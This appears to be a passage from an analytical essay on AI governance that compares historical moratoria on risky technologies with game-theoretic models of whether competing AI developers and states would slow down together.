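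The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The strictest level required air locks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, scientists had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. European biologists also worked on guidelines through a standing committee, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces its history. Within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules.

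The original moratorium lasted seven months. It held partly because the scientists would have borne a large share of any harm. An escaped microbe would have infected them and their staff first, and Berg had stopped his own work because he couldn't be sure it was safe. The NIH also funded the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the guidelines.

Commercial interest was growing at the same time. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer helped found Genentech in April 1976. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to copy the insulin gene, used a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team learned of the breach on February 4 but kept working with the results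 for weeks before destroying them. Yi sees little evidence in this race that anyone was effectively regulating the technology.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, are more favourable and point out that private companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there. These rules let companies make insulin and reassured the neighbours, so companies had good reason to comply. A ban on making insulin would have been a much harder test of their willingness to comply.

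### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, as they began talks on a permanent ban. They gave up the only sure way to find out whether a new warhead worked. President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume, but it didn't, and neither did the others. France, which had not agreed to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

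The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on September 1, 1961. By the end of the year it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest human-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. It had almost certainly prepared for them while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviet Union ended the moratorium.

In August 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect them from far away. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. France and China refused to sign. France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980, and no country has done so since.

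The 1963 treaty has lasted far longer than the moratorium, which held for less than three years, but it also required much less. Radioactive fallout decreased, but both superpowers carried out hundreds more tests underground and kept improving their weapons. The moratorium is the closer parallel for anyone who wants to slow AI capabilities rather than limit one of their side effects.

### Cloned and edited children

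In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning the next month and asked privately funded researchers to hold off. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998, many countries passed their own laws, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Biology is probably not the main obstacle, since scientists in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. But people gave up little by not cloning humans. A few infertile or grieving parents might have wanted a clone, but most people who want a child have other ways to have one.

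Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so descendants inherit the change. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier after 2012. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper, compares scientists' response with the events of the 1970s. In both cases, scientists first talked informally, then called for a ban in a journal, and then held a large conference. The organisers of the December 2015 conference said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

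In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made the practice a specific crime.

The argument that someone would inevitably do it was right in this case. Many laboratories had the skill, nobody could watch them all, and within three years of the conference He Jiankui had edited human embryos that were carried to birth. But no rush of imitators followed. Other scientists condemned He, and his case showed that a researcher who copied him would risk prison. Nobody feared falling behind him either, whereas a breach ended the restraint on nuclear tests because each side feared falling behind the other.

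### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Scientists sometimes give a virus new abilities so they can study how it might start a pandemic. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for such "gain-of-function" experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses if they were likely to make the virus deadlier or help it spread through the air among mammals. It also asked researchers to suspend work they had already begun. The NIH halted 21 projects and later let 10 continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. President Trump ordered another halt to funding in May 2025.

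The researchers gave up three years of work in a competitive field, and knowledge that might have helped with vaccines and early warning. The government could restrain them because it funded them. It could not do the same to laboratories with foreign or private money, so the pause covered only research it funded. No customers were waiting for the results, which made it easier for the government to wait three years before deciding on a permanent rule.

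### Longer lists of unbuilt technologies

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people develop or adopt far more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. They include fracking, genetically modified food, several kinds of weapon, recreational drugs, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), and much of medicine. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

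Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people tend to assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She also suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay.

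She also argues that there is no economic reason to build an AI system that would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else. Their willingness would be negative, and they would build it only by mistake. This is sound, but it helps only if developers believe that the next model is that dangerous, and companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it evidently don't.

AI Impacts, the research group Grace founded, later studied three cases in more depth. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by reducing global warming, and would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even small experiments. Another case was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials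 might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had passed the usual tests. A table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from this caution at trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives.

The group's explanation for the vaccine case is that the people who approve trials don't share in the gains. They take the blame if an approved trial goes badly and get little credit if it goes well, so they lean towards refusing. A government that wanted a slowdown to last could likewise give the power to approve new models to people who gain nothing from them.

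In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that bans or crushing regulations have halted progress in one industry while the rest of society continued to progress, as happened with nuclear power in the United States.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, is a broader survey. Some of its cases are very long delays. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other cases are projects that people planned or started and then abandoned. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never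 got past the design stage.

Few of these cases show the deliberate restraint that slowing AI would require. Weavers who never thought of a better shuttle, for example, did not choose to go without one. Maas says that governments dropped many projects because of cost, infighting or doubts about whether they would work, and that treaties, public opinion or real concern about risk seem to have decided only a few. Those few still refute the claim that people never leave a strategically useful technology unbuilt.

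Maas also argues that any such list is too short. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. Many decisions not to proceed left no public record. When people do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that its owners would have raced to build it if it could have.

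This is a good reason to distrust the impression that restraint is rare, but secrecy can also hide failures of restraint. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons, has been in force since 1975 and has 188 member states. Imperiale and Casadevall note that it has no provisions for verification, and that there is no documented case since 1975 of one state attacking another with a biological weapon. The Soviet Union nevertheless ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. Anyone listing cases of successful restraint in 1985 would have included the convention. Nobody can use such lists to calculate the probability that restraint will work, because they contain errors in both directions and there is no complete record of what people considered building.

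### Why AI may be a harder case

The strongest objection to the historical cases, as AI Impacts itself acknowledges, is that few of the actors wanted the technology badly. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but no company could collect them. Faster trials would have let drug companies sell their COVID-19 vaccines only a month or two earlier. Some private gains were still large, since drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials and would welcome a quicker method. But AI developers can charge for much more of the value they create. In 2023, AI Impacts described the sums at stake in its cases as large compared with the roughly $100 billion a year then going into AI. Anthropic alone has since committed about nine times that amount to future spending.

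Many of the actors also had an alternative. Vaccine makers had ordinary trials, and the nuclear powers had underground tests. The cases are therefore weaker evidence that people will give up a valuable technology, but they also suggest how to design a restriction that lasts. The 1963 treaty survived because governments could still legally get most of what they wanted from underground tests. AI developers could similarly keep selling and adapting today's models. But a substitute for the next model would have to offer comparable profit or military power without comparable danger, and underground testing didn't achieve that for nuclear weapons.

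Violations of an AI slowdown may also be harder to detect. AI Impacts points out that a half-built nuclear power plant is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. The recombinant DNA moratorium suggests that a rule can hold even when violations are hard to detect, since anyone with an ordinary laboratory could have broken it unseen and nobody is known to have done so. But a biologist who broke it would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have revealed the violation. He Jiankui likewise kept his work quiet until he claimed credit for it. An AI company could profit from a new model without announcing it, by using it internally to write software and do research.

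Biologists in 1974 were not yet in a commercial race, as AI companies are now, and they became less restrained once they were. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology took many steps to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. Companies now earn money from each new model, which helps them pay for the next.

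Companies in a commercial race can still be restrained. Drug companies compete fiercely but wait years for permission to sell their drugs. AI Impacts suggests that if Pfizer had deliberately infected volunteers against the regulators' rules, it would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps gone out of business. A government can put AI companies in the same position, at least within its own borders. A taboo among AI researchers is less likely to work. The taboo on geoengineering took hold before many people had careers in the subject, and it weakened when the editor of a major climate journal broke it. The number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years.

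Restraint could also have to be more complete for AI than for other technologies. The risk from nuclear power plants grows roughly in proportion to their number, so a country that prevents half of them removes about half the danger. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a rule that stopped all developers but one might achieve very little, even though it would be a major success for any of the earlier technologies.

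### Where AI stands among the cases

The judgements in this table are rough, but they show how differently placed the actors were.

| Case | Willingness to go ahead | Ease of detection | Actors able to do it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Moderate | Poor until someone published | Several groups, soon many | Held for seven months, then gave way to safety rules |
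| All nuclear tests, 1958–61 | High | Good in the air, poor underground | Three, then four | Held for almost three years, then collapsed |
| Nuclear tests in the air, from 1963 | Moderate, since underground tests were legal | Good | Five by 1964 | Three complied at once, the other two by 1980 |
| Human cloning | Low | Poor | Many | No confirmed birth |
| Germline editing | Low for most, high for a few | Poor | Many | One known offender, no rush to follow |
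| Gain-of-function work, 2014–17 | Moderate | Good for the funder, poor for outsiders | Many | Held for three years, for US-funded work only |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Very high | Fair for large training runs, poor for new methods | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries | Undecided |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear testing in 1958. Few actors can build the strongest models, they need equipment that others can notice, and each fears what a rival would do with a lead. The testing moratorium that began that year ended when the side that had prepared to resume carried out a burst of tests. AI developers may be harder to restrain because, unlike weapons designers, they also answer to customers and investors. But no government in 1958 thought that testing a bomb might accidentally destroy its own country. An AI developer or government that came to believe this about its next model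 would have a reason to stop even if its rivals carried on.

AI's place in the table will change, because cheaper chips and better methods will let more actors build any given model, with less equipment for outsiders to see. Human cloning has stayed rare under those conditions because hardly anyone wants it. No case in the table combines many able actors and poor detection with high willingness, but Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery does. He could see no way to stop it from spreading without extreme surveillance and policing.

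## When rivals prefer to slow down together

The moratorium on nuclear tests failed because neither side would hold back while the other tested. The heads of AI companies describe the same difficulty, but some say they would stop if everyone else did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Anthropic's Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why developers who all want to slow down find it so hard. Much depends on whether a developer would gain by speeding up while its rivals kept their word.

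### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If AI developers are in this position, each would prefer both going slowly to both rushing, but each gains by rushing even when the other goes slowly. Neither would then keep a promise to slow down unless something outside the game, such as a law with penalties, changed the payoffs.

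In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting whatever they expect the other to hunt. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can do better by changing only their own choice. Both prefer the stag, but each needs to be confident enough that the other will join the hunt before going after it.

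A slowdown needs enforcement for as long as it lasts if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but mostly reassurance if they are in a stag hunt. Developers' public statements don't reveal which game they are playing. A developer in a stag hunt would sincerely say that it would stop if its rivals did. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say the same thing, because it gains if its rivals believe it and slow down.

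### Carlsmith's example

Carlsmith thinks the prisoner's dilemma can make the situation look harder than it is. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligent AI. One of them puts the risk of human extinction at 50 per cent if it builds first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If people survive, the country that built first shapes the global order.

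The values given to those orders in this example are invented. The country values an order of its own at 1, the rival's at 0.2, a shared one at 0.6 and extinction at 0. Going slowly together is worth 90 per cent of 0.6, or 0.54, and rushing alone is worth 50 per cent of 1, or 0.50. If the rival rushes and the country doesn't, the country gets 40 per cent of 0.2, or 0.08. If both rush, each has an equal chance of being first, so the country gets the average of 0.50 and 0.08, or 0.29.

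| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The country should do what its rival does, whether that is going slowly or rushing. If the rival reasons the same way about its own AI, going slowly together and racing are both stable outcomes, and the game is a stag hunt. But if the country values a shared order at less than about 0.556, going slowly together brings it less than 0.50, and it should rush whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, as long as both countries still prefer going slowly together to a race.

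A stag hunt can also require a great deal of trust. In the table, the country gains only 0.04 by going slowly when its rival does, but loses 0.21 by going slowly when its rival rushes. It should therefore go slowly only if it is at least 84 per cent sure that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that assuming bad faith can be self-fulfilling, since a country that expects its rival to rush will rush too, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. With these payoffs, even moderate doubt would be enough to make the country rush. If the shared order were worth 0.8, the country would need to be only 49 per cent sure.

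He also describes a case in which the only stable outcome is for both countries to go slowly. This could happen if a second rushing country added to the danger, because its efforts to control its AI might fail even if the other's succeeded. In the example, a country would prefer to go slowly against a rushing rival only if both rushing raised the risk of extinction above about 87 per cent. If the two countries' chances of failure were independent, the risk would be 80 per cent, which is not quite high enough.

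### Whether the dangers add up

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) reports that people at an AI safety event in October disagreed about whether the AI race was a prisoner's dilemma. He analyses two parties that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, and finds that the type of game depends on whether their risks add together.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose each party gains 6 by starting, and one start does each party an average harm of either 5 or 8. A second start either doubles that harm or, if the dangers overlap completely, adds nothing to it.

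| Expected cost of one start | Dangers add up | Dangers overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Starting always gains 1, but if both start, each loses 4: prisoner's dilemma | Starting always pays, and if both start, each gains 1: no dilemma |
| 8 | Starting always loses 2: nobody starts | Starting loses 2 if the other waits and gains 6 if the other starts: stag hunt |

Overlapping dangers create the stag hunt because a party that expects the other to start would be no safer by waiting. The dangers largely overlap if one uncontrolled AI would be enough to destroy everyone. Two careless developers are still probably more dangerous than one, so the real situation is somewhere between the columns.

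People who think AI is fairly safe may believe they are in the case marked "no dilemma". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that starts out this way. In each round, the two players earn 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely, so without any further risk they would have no reason to want an agreement. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Once that risk can reach about 13 per cent, both players earn more over the whole race by developing safely, although unsafe play remains tempting in every round. The study found that falling behind drove players to develop unsafely.

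### A race against a rising safety threshold

Developers can change speed at any time and respond to one another, while safety research continues. A model with only a one-off choice between rushing and going slowly therefore omits much of what makes a slowdown hard to keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Amodei's call for pacing, includes these features. It examines when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government telling them to.

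At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two years adds two units. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

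There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good can strike at any time. Its yearly rate is the hazard, λ, which may grow with the distance above the threshold. A hazard of 0.1 means a chance of about 9.5 per cent in the first year and 63 per cent within ten. Until disaster strikes, firm i earns profits at the rate

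exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_j is the rival's capability. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a yearly rate r.

The simplest case has a constant hazard and two firms that start level at the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If both pace at speed g, they stay at the threshold and run no risk. Each firm's profit grows at the rate g(α − β), so the present value of all its future profits is

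Pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but each year also carries the hazard λ:

Racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when the number under its fraction is no larger than the one under the other. The discount rate then cancels out, leaving

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the hazard that racing adds each year, and the right side is the profit growth that rivals give up by pacing. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the cutoff is a hazard of 0.1 a year. Pacing is worth 5 in this example, while racing is worth 6.7 at a hazard of 0.05 and 3.3 at a hazard of 0.2.

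Below the cutoff, pacing can't last. A firm that races while its rival paces sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger as if both raced, and it earns at least as much. If both firms would do better racing than pacing, either one can therefore gain by breaking away. Above the cutoff, a firm no longer gains by breaking away, because its rival sees it speed up and does the same, so it faces the danger of racing without getting a lead.

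Fudenberg and Koh also find an upper cutoff, at (1 − g)α, or 0.25 in the example. It comes from the choice facing a firm at the threshold whose rival is some way behind and always races. If the leader stays at the threshold for a year instead of racing, it permanently loses (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids a year's hazard. Above the upper cutoff, waiting is better, at least until the rival catches up, so it is no longer an equilibrium for firms to always race.

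| Hazard in the example | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both |

In the middle range, the firms face a stag hunt. Both prefer to pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to race. The range has width (1 − g)β, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range in which they may fail to coordinate. It widens because stronger rivalry makes joint racing less profitable, so pacing becomes possible at a lower hazard. If β rose from 0.3 to 0.45 in the example, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.1 to 0.025 and the upper one would stay the same.

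Firms can fail to coordinate even when the losses involved are small. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival races, and 0.3448 if it races at once. The firm chooses to race because it earns 1.5 per cent more that way.

Restraint begins only at hazards that look very high. The firms in the example still race at a hazard of 0.05 a year, which means a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, partly because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of the harm to society. The values of α and β here are invented too, and a smaller gain from each step would lower both cutoffs. Still, the result is a reason not to expect commercial self-interest to hold developers back from risks of a few per cent a year.

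Firms that would have kept to a slowdown from the start may refuse to begin one late. If the frontier has already passed the threshold, level firms can pause until safety catches up and then pace, but their existing models remain a risk while they wait. With a hazard of 0.2 in the example, they would pause if safety needed no more than about 1.6 years to catch up. If it needed longer, both would do better to keep racing.

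### Models that rivals can't see

Pacing works in this model because a firm that speeds up gains no lead before its rival responds. But in reality, developers use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it, and the rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that cheats can then race for the length of the delay while its rival is still pacing, and it keeps its lead after the rival finds out and starts racing too.

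Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any delay, and at or above the upper one it can survive any delay. Between the two there is a longest delay that pacing can survive. With the same numbers and a constant hazard, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

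So secrecy does the most damage when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. It would do more if firms in the model could profit from hidden systems. In the model, a capability earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased system for research immediately. Anything that lets rivals learn of progress sooner, such as outside evaluators working inside each company, would make cheating less attractive.

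### A frontrunner and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines a moratorium on superintelligence between two states, one of which, the frontrunner, is ahead. Each state chooses to race or pause. A state that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries no risk. The frontrunner is more likely to win if both states make the same choice. A state improves its chances of winning if it races while its rival pauses.

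A safe win is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be larger than the value of winning. When technological uncertainty, σ, is small, even a slight lead almost decides the race.

The paper gives formulas for the value of C at which each state would switch from racing to pausing. The results below use W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and express C as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

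| Frontrunner's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but it makes the laggard less willing, because rushing is its best chance of winning. If the lead is moderate, the laggard's reluctance can prevent a moratorium that two evenly matched states could have kept. If the lead is large, the frontrunner may pause even while the laggard races.

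The winner's advantage and σ also matter a good deal. If the two states are level and the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a joint pause becomes possible at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has a similar effect, because states that aren't sure a sprint would win have less reason to sprint. It also lowers the point at which both states pause without needing any trust from 8.9 to 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that such a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and companies and governments have also come to expect more from winning. Evidence of growing fear doesn't show whether that fear has grown faster than the expected value of winning.

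The model also favours pausing by assuming that a state that pauses faces no risk and can still win, though more slowly. If a pause left a 5 per cent risk, states would gain less by choosing it. The paper itself lists further limits, including its assumptions that each state chooses only once and that both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. They are responding to people who want the United States to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every intellectual task. Those people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which the winner could dominate everyone else. The paper starts with that game and changes its payoffs in three steps.

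| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they oppose | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The dangers in the second row include losing control of AI, deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival from winning, and a collapse of nuclear deterrence if AI helps one side find the other's submarines and missiles. Technical research can't prevent all of these, and laws and treaties take time. Racing also leaves less time for the research. If models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it.

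The paper suggests that a small lead may not be enough for a country to dominate its rivals. The country might need to be many generations ahead, and it may never get there if rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. With the payoff from racing alone reduced to 3, racing and holding back are now equally good replies to a rival that holds back, and the final step makes the game a stag hunt.

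The argument depends mostly on that step, which assumes some of what countries would need to achieve. The payoff for holding back rises from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate could share safety research, prevent misuse and lower the risk of war. A country that expects a truce without these benefits would still face the payoffs in the third row, where racing leaves it no worse off than holding back if its rival holds back, and better off if its rival races.

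The authors say their numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes. A ranking is enough to identify a stag hunt, but not to work out how much trust the countries need. If the numbers in the last row are taken literally, each country needs to be only one-third sure that the other will slow down, compared with 84 per cent in Carlsmith's example.

A common objection is that the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain of this, but they deny that anyone can be certain. Racing gives a rival a reason to race too, and holding back makes the rival less likely to do so. They also argued in 2025 that no race between states had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and developers published many of their best models. This is a good argument against assuming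 that a country such as China must already be racing. It applies less to companies, which were competing hard at the time and have since promised to spend far more.

### More than two players

All of these models have two players. In Carlsmith's example, the country had to be 84 per cent sure that its one rival would not rush. If there were four rivals, each deciding independently, and any one of them could spoil the slowdown by rushing, the country would have to be about 96 per cent sure of each. With nine rivals, it would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

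Dasdan goes further and treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. He ranks governing transformative AI as a worse coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, using an index he calls heuristic. But he applies the prisoner's dilemma only where a developer gains more by defecting whatever the others do, and he acknowledges that arms races can also be stag hunts. His disagreement with Carlsmith is therefore mainly about the payoffs. Having more players strengthens his case if each bears a smaller part of the harm it causes, but weakens it if a single careless developer could destroy everyone, including itself.

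The number of players matters less when they have quick and reliable information about each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, where firms can't restart once they have stopped, Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that see each other's decisions immediately will not push the technology past the point where a firm left alone in the race would prefer to stop. Past that point, either firm could stop and count on the other to follow. The same reasoning extends to any number of firms, because each can expect that if it stops, the rest will stop in turn, including the last one. But this requires every firm to see what every other firm decides and to know that they all understand the danger.

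### If safety doesn't keep advancing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whether firms race or pause. This matters because g appears in both cutoffs:

| Rate at which safety advances | Pacing becomes possible at a hazard of | Permanent racing ends above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Faster safety work helps because firms can finish pacing sooner and so give up less profit. But many researchers think safety work depends on having more capable models to study, or to do the research. If pacing cut the rate of progress on safety from 0.5 to 0.2, firms would prefer it only if they saw a hazard of at least 0.16. If pacing stopped safety progress altogether, it would become a permanent pause, and the cutoff would rise to 0.2. Pacing could instead speed up safety work if developers moved staff and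 chips from building stronger models to making them safe.

AI that speeds up AI research would also raise firms' top speed. If that speed rose from 1 to 2 while safety still advanced at 0.5, firms would give up three times as much growth by pacing, and the lower cutoff would rise to 0.3. If the speed of safety work doubled as well, the cutoff would fall only to 0.2. A slowdown that firms would choose today might therefore not last through a large acceleration in research, unless the danger also grew.

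In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, firms also eventually escape the danger, either because it ends when they stop or because safety catches up. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers a risk that remains after everyone has stopped. Firms then weigh the profit from another step only against the danger that step adds. A hazard that is severe but no longer rising gives them no reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of AI makes them race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect. If people come to believe that existing AI has already put them in grave danger, they may become less willing to slow down.

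### A rival who denies the risk

Carlsmith points out that an actor who doesn't believe in the danger fits neither game, because it will rush whatever others do and sees no benefit in an agreement. In his example, a country that thinks the risk of extinction is zero expects a payoff of 1 from rushing alone and 0.6 from going slowly together. It also expects 0.6 if both rush, so it would gain nothing from even a perfectly enforced slowdown, and would refuse one if delay had any downside. A rival that believes in the danger then expects 0.29 from rushing and 0.08 from going slowly, so it rushes too. By that rival's estimate, the risk of extinction rises from 10 to 55 per cent.

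A country can have this effect without denying the risk outright. Suppose it thinks that going slowly cuts the danger to a fifth, as in Carlsmith's figures, but isn't sure how large the danger is. The table shows how high the risk from its own rushed AI would have to be for it to hold back when its rival is going slowly.

| | Shared order worth 0.6 | Shared order worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction worth 0 | 45% | 12% |
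| Extinction worth −5 | 8% | 2% |

A country that puts the risk of extinction at 40 per cent would still rush if it considers extinction only slightly worse than living under its rival's order (the top left case). If it considers extinction far worse than defeat, it would hold back even at 8 per cent. People who want a slowdown can therefore make it more stable by persuading governments that the risk is high, that defeat would be bearable, and that a shared order would be good.

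In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whether pacing is possible depends on the more sceptical firm. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.2 and the other thinks it is 0.05, the sceptical firm expects 6.7 from racing and 5 from pacing, so it races. The more worried firm can't remove the danger by holding back, because its rival now sets the frontier, so it does better to race too. Even a leader whose hazard estimate was above the upper cutoff would wait only until the sceptical firm caught up.

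The moratorium model gives a similar result. A state that sees no risk in racing always races, because racing improves its chance of winning. An evenly matched rival that does see the risk would then pause only if it thought a catastrophe about nine times as bad as winning is good, and its pause would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent. If that rival were instead the frontrunner, with an 88 per cent chance of winning, its pause would cut the risk to about 6 per cent, and it would be willing to pause even if it thought a catastrophe much less bad. So a moratorium that needs both states to believe in the risk may still partly work when only one does, if that state is far ahead.

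Denying the danger also weakens the reply to the objection that a rival will race anyway. Holding back can reassure a country that races out of fear, but it won't sway one that races because it expects a safe and valuable prize. Penalties could still deter that country, even if it kept denying the danger.

A developer usually doesn't know which kind of rival it has. *Racing to Ruin* supposes that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms think this likely enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even when both firms would have been willing to stop. If firms trust each other more, either stopping or racing is possible. If trust is higher still, a firm is willing to stop first, and two reasonable firms become increasingly unlikely to race forever.

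How much the firms need to trust each other depends on the danger and on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. The example here uses the profit figures above, a hazard of 0.6 while the race continues, and an average delay of a year before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Under these assumptions, a firm will stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 52 per cent likely to follow. With a hazard of 1, the minimum is 27 per cent.

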